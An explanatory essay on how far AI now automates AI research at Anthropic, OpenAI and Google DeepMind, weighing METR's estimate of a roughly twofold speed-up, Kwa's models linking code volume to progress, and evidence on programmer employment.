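Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Campbell (2026) sensibly puts "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, since the result depends on what the word means.

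A category like this can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose Claude's share of the work on a typical project grew from 40% to 60% over six months. If "leading" means doing more than half the work, the project would newly count as led by Claude. The rise from under 1% to 26% may partly reflect many projects crossing such a threshold at around the same time.

Claude writes about nine tenths of the code, but people still lead about three quarters of the research and development. The engineers are therefore almost completely exposed to automation in typing code, but much less exposed in directing a project.

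### OpenAI's Codex repository

Outsiders can check some of this for OpenAI because the code of its Codex agent is public. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, estimated how long each change would take one experienced engineer who knew the code and worked without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided it equally among the days on which the contributor made commits for that pull request.

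The result is an estimate of how many hours of unaided work each contributor produced on each day of visible work:

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

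Nobody can do 24 hours' work in a day unaided, so the last column suggests that AI was doing much of the work. The sharp rise in early 2026 followed the release of more reliable models in November 2025. But even in the latest quarter, about 75% of the days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work, so very large gains from AI were still uncommon among people building one of the best-known coding agents.

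The exact shares are uncertain. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Splitting the hours among commit dates can also create impossible days even when the engineer didn't use AI. If an engineer works on a change for three days but commits it only on the third, all the hours land on that day. This problem existed in 2025 too, so it doesn't easily explain the increase. Like METR with its transcripts, Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper limit on the time AI saved.

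### What Google DeepMind found

At Google, too, AI does more of the writing of code than the directing of it. According to The Decoder, AI generates 75% of Google's new code and human developers then review it. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of the company's own AI research but that people remained involved. According to the news site Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which leaves about 12% that an agent handled by itself.

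This 12% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 90%, because DeepMind measured whether a person took any part in a change, while Anthropic measured who wrote the code. If an engineer tells an agent to fix a fault, redirects it once and approves the result, DeepMind would count the change in the other 88%, while Anthropic would count all the code as Claude's. The companies may therefore be much closer in how much they automate than their headline figures suggest. DeepMind's result also makes the others more credible, because a company that only wanted to advertise its tools would be unlikely to publish it.

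### Choosing goals

The best objection to this argument is that engineers who build AI tools spend more of their time on decisions that AI can't yet make reliably. Anthropic says its new employees are assigned tasks such as fixing a broken export button, while more experienced ones investigate why a network slows down and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude is strong at the first kind of work, increasingly good at the second and weakest at the third. Exposure within the company probably falls with seniority, so an average across all its engineers would hide the difference.

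Engineers who spend more time choosing goals and judging results have less work that agents could do, but they can still be more exposed if they hand over a larger share of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer at an AI company spends 40% of the week choosing goals and judging results, while an engineer at the online shop spends 20%. If agents could do everything else, they could do 60% of the AI company engineer's work and 80% of the shop engineer's. If the AI company engineer hands over 90% of what agents can do and the shop engineer hands over 50%, agents do 54% of the AI company engineer's work and 40% of the shop engineer's.

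Anthropic replies to the objection that AI seldom advances through a single brilliant idea. Most progress, it says, comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which suits agents well. It also argues that research judgement may be a skill like any other, which models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The next-step comparison gives this second argument some support, but the models' 20% result when the researcher had chosen well suggests they still have a long way to go.

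### Company figures and missing statistics

Most of the numbers come from companies that sell the tools, and two of Anthropic's main measures rely on Claude to judge Claude. The companies also decide what outsiders may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about AI's role in the company's research. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. It plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would make its figures easier to trust.

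Not all of a company's motives favour exaggeration. Anthropic uses the same evidence to argue that the world should be able to slow AI development, and high figures can attract regulation as well as customers. Epoch AI's independent analysis of the public Codex data also shows growing use of AI, though with smaller effects.

Comparing engineers who build AI with other developers is harder still, because official US statistics don't separate them from developers who maintain online shops. Anthropic's exposure ranking uses the same occupations, so it can't show which group is more exposed. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how many researchers they employ and how those people spend their time. With matching records from ordinary software firms, such data would allow a direct comparison.

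Job titles are also becoming a poorer guide to who writes code. OpenAI reports that at least a quarter of the work that people in business roles did with Codex was engineering or coding. If someone in finance can build a small internal tool with an agent, an engineer no longer needs to. Engineers' tasks can therefore move to AI without appearing in records of the engineers' own use.

### What the engineers say about their work

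The builders' own accounts are consistent with the figures. One Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". Another said that people have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times as fast as before. A third thought people's remaining advantage was "seeing the bigger picture". Managers report a similar change. In *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, Schillings (2026), a vice-president of research at the company, describes a shift from writing code to specifying, checking and designing systems.

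Some miss what the old way of working gave them. One person at Anthropic recalled that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, which created a sense of mutual obligation. Claude is faster and creates no such obligation, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". On good days, it seems to another employee that "nothing I do matters", because everything is automated and better than a person could manage. On bad days, everything breaks and they realise they no longer understand their own recent work.

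Anthropic collected these remarks from internal discussions and published them with permission, so they are not a representative sample. Still, a company only promoting its product would probably have left out the last two. In the 2025 interviews, one engineer had already said the job was like coming in every day to put yourself out of work.

Some engineers don't mind losing the coding. Another engineer in the 2025 study had expected to miss it, but realised that their enjoyment had come from what the code made possible. For someone like this, automation removes the tedious part of the job and leaves the rewarding part, at least while people still choose the goals.

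The companies give broader reasons for continuing. OpenAI argues that automated research could improve people's lives and help make AI safe, since an automated researcher can also work on safety. It adds that these benefits don't settle whether to pursue rapid self-improvement. Anthropic says a slower pace would probably be good if every leading developer slowed down and could verify that the others had too, but it argues that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead. An engineer who has doubts about the work but expects a colleague to take over any task they refuse could reason the same way, though the argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to carry on.

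Many employees at leading AI companies want the option of slowing automated AI development. By September 2026, 1,386 of them had signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development.

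## How much does AI speed up the companies that build it?

After eleven weeks of research at Anthropic, METR estimated that in October 2026 the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. AI writes most of the code at both companies, so the amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of how fast a company's models are improving.

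### Code, coding, research and progress

An engineer might think that more worked examples would make a model better at arithmetic. Coding a test of this idea by hand might take eight hours and 100 lines. With an agent, it might take one hour and 200 lines. But someone still has to choose the experiment, interpret the result and convince colleagues, so the engineer's total output rises by much less than a factor of eight. The company's rate of progress, meaning how quickly its models improve, may rise by even less, because the experiment also needs computing power.

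Under Redwood Research's definition, a fourfold speed-up in total output means AI is as useful to a company as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast without AI.

### From eight times the code to 1.8 times the progress

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what a rise in lines of code implies for the other quantities. The starting point was Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI did nothing for the other half, and that a new line of code was worth as much as an old one. The simplest model is then:

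researcher's output = code^0.5 × everything else^0.5

The exponent for code is the share of time that coding used to take. If that share was one half, and code rises eightfold while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8.

For the next step, Kwa borrowed a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

company's progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

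If researchers produce 2.8 times as much with the same computing power, progress is about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to produce 3.5 times as much to make progress twice as fast.

The result depends heavily on what share of researchers' time coding used to take. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. If the true share was 30%, about the highest of the survey estimates for ordinary developers, a researcher's output would be only 1.9 times as high and the company's progress 1.4 times as fast. But AI probably helps with more than code. If the share was 50% and AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, a researcher's output would be 3.2 times as high instead of 2.8.

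Kwa also considered that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. In one version of the model, the speed-up for high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. For example, if AI sped up coding a throwaway chart 27-fold, it would speed up coding an AI training program threefold. This assumption lowers the estimated gain in a researcher's output to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

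### Wordy code and barely useful code

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, an eightfold increase in lines means its engineers produce 4.4 times as much as before.

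Some code also does something new that hardly anyone needs. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that charts all the tasks in a project, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code.

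| Assumption | Rise in useful code | Researcher's output | Company's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Code is 1.8 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Rush's suggestion | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It later rose to eight times the old level, but the models behind that rise did not seem much wordier. Kwa's central estimate for a researcher's output is about 2.5 times. Rush thinks this estimate relies too much on a single measure. That criticism is fair, since the table shows that plausible corrections remove more than half of the gain in progress.

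### What the 45-fold figure adds

Anthropic reported a far larger increase in its October securities filing, with daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae. The unit and baseline match those of the June figure, but the two may count different code. The June account counts code that engineers merged, while the filing, as Infobae reports it, counts code they contributed. Kwa's version also divides by everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, which may include people who aren't engineers. Anthropic described the eightfold rise as that of "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that it is an average, which a few people running many agents could pull up.

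If the two figures measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months, after rising only 40% in the previous quarter. The simple formula would then put a researcher's output at 6.7 times the old level and the company's progress at 2.8 times.

But the formula is much less reliable at 45 than at eight. It assumes an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, of 1 between code and the rest of a researcher's work. Kwa's fuller model allows other values and lets researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. With *g* for the speed-up in coding, *M* for the rise in code and *U* for the rise in a researcher's output:

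*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1)

*U* = (0.5*g*^(*σ* − 1) + 0.5)^(1/(*σ* − 1))

There are several ways to arrive at eight times the code. If *σ* is 0.5, code is worth little without the other work, so researchers cut their coding time from 50% to 17% of the week. They can then produce eight times the code only if coding has become 23 times as fast. If *σ* is 2, they raise coding to 83% of the week, and a speed-up of 4.8 is enough. A researcher's output comes out almost the same either way, but at 45 times the code it does not:

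| *σ* | Researcher's output if code rises 8 times | Researcher's output if code rises 45 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 2.91 times | 12.2 times |

Kwa found that the elasticity, *σ*, makes the least difference when the amount of code rises about 7.4 times, and the June figure happened to be close to this. If code has risen 45-fold and *σ* is unknown, the gain could be anywhere from about fourfold to twelvefold, even before correcting for wordy or useless code.

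### Why is Kwa's elasticity higher than the one for GitHub?

Kwa argues that *σ* must be at least 0.5 at Anthropic, because lower values would mean that researchers hardly code any more. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for developers on GitHub. At that value, in Kwa's model, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if they coded about 270 times as fast and spent less than 2% of the week coding.

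The GitHub estimate measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of reviewing or publishing, while Kwa's measures how well it can make up for a shortage of a researcher's other work. A script for one experiment needs no release and has no users, so it may run into fewer bottlenecks than an app. Demirer and colleagues fitted the GitHub value to the effects of autocomplete and assumed that effort at the later stages stayed the same, whereas Kwa inferred a minimum from how researchers would divide their time if they always chose the most useful work.

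That inference also treats the line count as a measure of useful code, which is probably the main reason for the gap. If Rush is right and useful code has risen only 2.5 times, an elasticity of 0.25 would require coding to be six times as fast and to take about 20% of the week, both of which are plausible. Anthropic could largely settle the question by recording how its researchers spend their time.

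### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR took a more direct approach by measuring how fast the models improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

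METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. METR is funded by donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

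The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so researchers can compare models from different years. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which determines whether a step from 150 to 160 is as large as one from 140 to 150. With other assumptions and methods, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

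When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer internal models don't fit that account, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, Anthropic's own figure, to 1.9.

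METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also rests on evidence that Anthropic removed before publication, so readers have to trust METR. METR says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. METR's team was not unanimous in its judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

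### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. That would mean AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to Kwa's 1.8, but the agreement means little because Kwa's figure is for an earlier quarter and could easily have been 1.3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR thinks other factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

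A change in how companies train models is another possible cause. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures across the industry and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Because these models first appeared in late 2024, they can't easily explain a break in October 2025. They could still inflate METR's result somewhat, since its baseline includes months before Anthropic had a reasoning model.

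One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try many more. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's workplace chat, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Developers in its 2025 study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and the Anthropic staff, who answered by clicking an emoji, probably hadn't measured their speed.

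But the polls don't contradict a company speed-up of two, because researchers may have to become much more productive to double a company's progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument goes like this:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to more than double their pace for the total to double. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2.
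2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. For a speed-up of two to three, that means four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. After months of faster progress the remaining ones are harder, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

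Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress takes only 3.5 times the labour, because the formula counts improvements from training compute and methods together. The estimate therefore depends as much on the choice of formula as on the line count. If a researcher's output had really risen 6.7 times, the company would be 2.8 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, but about 1.8 times as fast by the first two steps of Cotra's argument.

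### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up

Anthropic has to estimate how much AI speeds up its progress because its safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. According to Cotra, the threshold requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the cause plausibly be AI doing the research rather than more compute.

In April 2026, Anthropic said it was "well short" of such a doubling. In August, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

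The confidential version of the August report gave a central estimate of just below two, Brinsa writes, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

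METR had also criticised an earlier estimate, from February, for which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions.

By the time METR published in November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. Whether it has depends partly on how strictly one reads the second condition, because METR's guess of 80% puts AI's own contribution below a doubling.

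Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's result therefore surprised even some researchers who follow the subject closely, which makes it less likely that METR found what it expected.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

The best evidence against a general acceleration comes from Google. According to Decrypt, the company's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The model scored above the trend, but the report attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

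Google DeepMind was also keeping up with its rivals. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and closer to the top than any Gemini model since February. Apparently, a company can keep up without a measurable gain from AI, at least for a while, if it can spend more on chips.

In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements can be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI might do a growing share of the work just to keep progress on its previous trend. The report may also describe an earlier period than the interview, and an executive giving an interview has more reason to praise the company's AI than people writing a safety report.

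The difference between the two companies could be real. Most Google engineers use Gemini models, which trailed the best models for much of 2026, so Google may have gained less from using them. The difference could also come from measurement, because each company has its own index. METR's lowest estimate for Anthropic, 1.1, would look much like a steady trend.

### What would be left for people to do?

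If computing power is the next bottleneck, faster researchers will soon stop helping. An agent can prepare ten experiments in an afternoon, but they may all wait for the same chips. Greenblatt's formula has no such limit, because enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Suppose instead that the elasticity between the two is 0.5, which makes the formula:

company's progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute)

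With compute unchanged, ten times the labour would make progress twice as fast, and unlimited labour would make it only 2.2 times as fast. A company with ten times the labour would therefore already have nearly all the speed-up it could get. The most valuable human work would be deciding which experiments to run with the available compute, and models still do this worse than a researcher who has chosen well. An engineer who mainly turns other people's ideas into code would have little left to contribute.

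Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked closely at this bottleneck or what it found.

In Kwa's more moderate scenario, how researchers spend their week depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. At 0.5, coding shrinks to a sixth of the week, and they spend the rest planning experiments, interpreting them and talking to colleagues. At 2, they spend most of the week directing agents that write code. Companies would hire for different skills in each case, even though the job titles would be the same.

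If METR and Cotra are right and the acceleration feeds on itself, neither arrangement would last long. METR still mainly describes AI helping people do research, though staff described early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. As models take over more of the choices as well as the code, people would be left to set the overall aims and check whether a new model is safe to use. They would also have less time for each check, because a company that improves its models twice as fast has half as long to examine each step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to slow its work on capabilities so that safety measures could catch up.

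## What happens to programmers' jobs?

The number of people in the United States who code for a living was still growing in early 2026, but growth has averaged about 1% a year since ChatGPT's release, down from almost 5% before. Young people have fared worst, mainly because employers are hiring fewer beginners, and researchers disagree about how much of this AI has caused. Whether the total eventually falls depends on how much more software people buy as it gets cheaper and how much of an engineer's remaining work AI takes over.

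### Slower growth in coding jobs

Crane and Soto, the Federal Reserve economists, identified coders using O\*NET's rating, from 1 to 5, of how important programming is to each occupation, with a cutoff of 2.76. They didn't use the official group of computer occupations because it includes help-desk staff, who hardly code, and leaves out some people who do. Their own group includes programmers, software developers, web developers and database administrators, but not the managers of computer departments. It made up 3.7% of US employment in 2022, or about 5.8 million people.

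According to a monthly government survey of households, coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. That could simply mean that the industries employing coders had a bad few years. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries:

benchmark growth = Σ *sᵢ* × *gᵢ*

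Here *sᵢ* is the share of all coders who work in industry *i*, and *gᵢ* is the growth rate of non-coder employment in that industry. Suppose 60% of coders work in industries growing by 1% a year and 40% in industries growing by 4%. The benchmark is then 2.2%. If coder employment grows by only 0.2%, the two-percentage-point shortfall is specific to coders.

Coder employment growth was already about one percentage point a year below the benchmark before ChatGPT, and the gap then widened by about three points. Slow growth in the industries that employ coders therefore explains only a small part of the overall slowdown, though it explains over 40% in industries where at least a tenth of the staff are coders. Over three years, a shortfall of three points a year adds up to roughly 500,000 coding jobs that would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs,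 since many of the people who would have held them probably found work in other occupations, some of which may now involve coding with AI.

The result holds without software developers, the largest occupation in the group, and the jobs least exposed to AI showed no consistent slowdown. But when Crane and Soto made the group a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates lost statistical significance. They also found no break in coders' average pay.

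### Workers aged 22 to 25

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked at age in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used records from the payroll company ADP that followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups is now 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89% of its November 2022 level rather than 110%). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

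The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because of a wave of dismissals. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in those with little exposure.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates these figures every month, charts software developers separately. Employment fell a lot among those aged 22 to 25, fell modestly among the next-youngest group, and grew among older developers. *Software Developer Jobs Have Dropped 20% Since 2022* (Batycka, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a fall of nearly 20% in the youngest group, though its headline omits the age limit. That figure may come from the same payroll data, so it adds little independent support.

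In ADP's payroll records, young workers' employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024. ADP's customers are larger than average and don't represent the whole economy, and a national survey put the difference at only two points. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources almost agree, at 23 and 21 points. Many programmers work in these industries, so the payroll data are probably a better guide to their jobs than to young people's jobs in general.

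### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

Among other changes in 2022, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, eight months before ChatGPT's release, which made new projects more expensive to finance. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed, and theirs is one of two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations falling after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT's release.

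Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, and the gap hardly changed. But those estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss the effect on software firms. Still, interest rates peaked long before mid-2026, while the gap kept widening.

Over-hiring explains part of the slowdown. Employment in the software industry grew by about 10% a year during the pandemic and then stopped growing. Crane and Soto found that by mid-2025, employment in coder-heavy industries was where its growth before the pandemic would have predicted. Over-hiring accounts for weak hiring in those industries as a whole, but not for coders falling behind their colleagues within them. A tax change might explain why coders fell behind. From 2022, US companies had to spread the cost of developing software over several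 years when calculating their taxable profits, which made developers more expensive. Studies disagree about whether this reduced spending. The slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the tax change should matter less.

Education is harder to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap among young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18 points to nine. Perhaps the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. But AI is also particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

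AI seems to have become important later than the headline dates imply. With the fullest set of controls, the decline among young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford lab attributes the earlier decline to other causes. The gap that Crane and Soto measure also widens mainly from mid-2024. Coding agents didn't spread until 2025, so any effect in 2024 must have come from chatbots, autocomplete or employers' expectations. A firm that expects to need fewer coders soon may stop hiring now to avoid layoffs later, even if AI hasn't yet saved it any work.

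### Studies that find little effect

Most studies of total employment find little effect from AI. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 in the least exposed fifth. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at software-producing firms that adopted AI. These totals can hide a fall in employment among beginners, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample.

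Evidence from Denmark is a more serious challenge to the view that AI is the cause. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age there, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, those firms should have cut back most. In American data, however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment barely changed. Lambert and Schindler attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found a link with AI.

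AI has probably reduced the hiring of young programmers since about 2024, but nobody has separated its effect from those of other causes well enough to say by how much.

### Why cheaper code can mean fewer engineers or more

If an engineer can do more in a day, the same amount of software needs fewer engineers. But the software also gets cheaper, so customers may order more of it. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, written *ε*. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises purchases by about 2%.

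Suppose labour is the only cost of making software and all savings reach the buyer. AI makes engineers *A* times as productive, so the price falls to 1/*A* of its old level and purchases grow by a factor of *A*^*ε*. Each unit now needs 1/*A* as much labour. Employment therefore changes by a factor of

*A*^*ε* × 1/*A* = *A*^(*ε* − 1)

With 1.3 times the productivity, the price falls by 23%, and the result depends on the elasticity:

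| Elasticity of demand | Software bought | Engineers' jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +14% | −12% |
| 1 | +30% | No change |
| 2 | +69% | +30% |

The online shop needs only one spreadsheet of monthly orders, no matter how cheap it is to make, so demand for that kind of work is inelastic. But a lower price could make it worth building many of the features that have sat in the shop's issue list for years.

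Nobody knows how elastic demand is for software as a whole. Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run, once businesses have had time to invent products that cheap code makes possible. In the app stores, the number of new apps rose sharply while total use of them did not, which gives some reason for caution. Most apps are free to download, though, and a company's demand for its own internal software may behave differently.

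Automation can greatly reduce the need for a kind of worker without reducing their number, as it did with bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of tellers' work, yet the number of tellers stayed roughly flat for decades, partly because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Crane and Soto applied their benchmark to tellers and found that teller numbers would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank jobs.

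### When the formula fails

The formula is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour is only half the cost of software, and the rest goes on servers and other things that AI doesn't make cheaper, the price falls by 11.5% instead of 23%. At an elasticity of 2, purchases then rise by 28%, slightly less than the rise in productivity, so employment falls by about 2% instead of growing by 30%. The result is the same if labour is the only cost but the seller keeps half the savings as profit. In either case, employment grows only if the elasticity is above about 2.1.

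The productivity factor *A* also has to cover the whole job. An engineer who codes twice as fast but waits for reviews isn't twice as productive, so using the rise in lines of code for *A* would greatly overstate the effect in either direction. The formula also leaves out the cost of running the agents and any change in engineers' pay.

The formula also treats all engineers alike, although a company may need fewer beginners and more people with experience. And it assumes that an engineer does the work. If the shop's accountant can get a reliable feature directly from an agent, demand for software may grow tenfold without creating a job for an engineer. When the elasticity is above 1, the formula predicts that the number of engineers will keep growing as productivity rises, which stops making sense once software can be built without them.

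### Layoffs blamed on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that more capable AI will not cause mass layoffs in software. They begin with companies that seem to have made such layoffs already:

- **Block**, a financial technology company, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder credited AI. But its staff had more than tripled during the pandemic, it was under financial pressure, and one of its data scientists reported "very limited gains in productivity".
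- **Snap** cut about 1,000 jobs in April, also citing AI. An activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the cuts fell on one division, augmented reality, across many kinds of role.
- **Intuit** cut 3,000 jobs in May while announcing deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press connected the two, but the chief executive said AI had nothing to do with the cuts.

Narayanan and Kapoor say every story of AI-driven engineering layoffs they checked did not hold up, for similar reasons. They also cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than money trouble. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part. By late May 2026, only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

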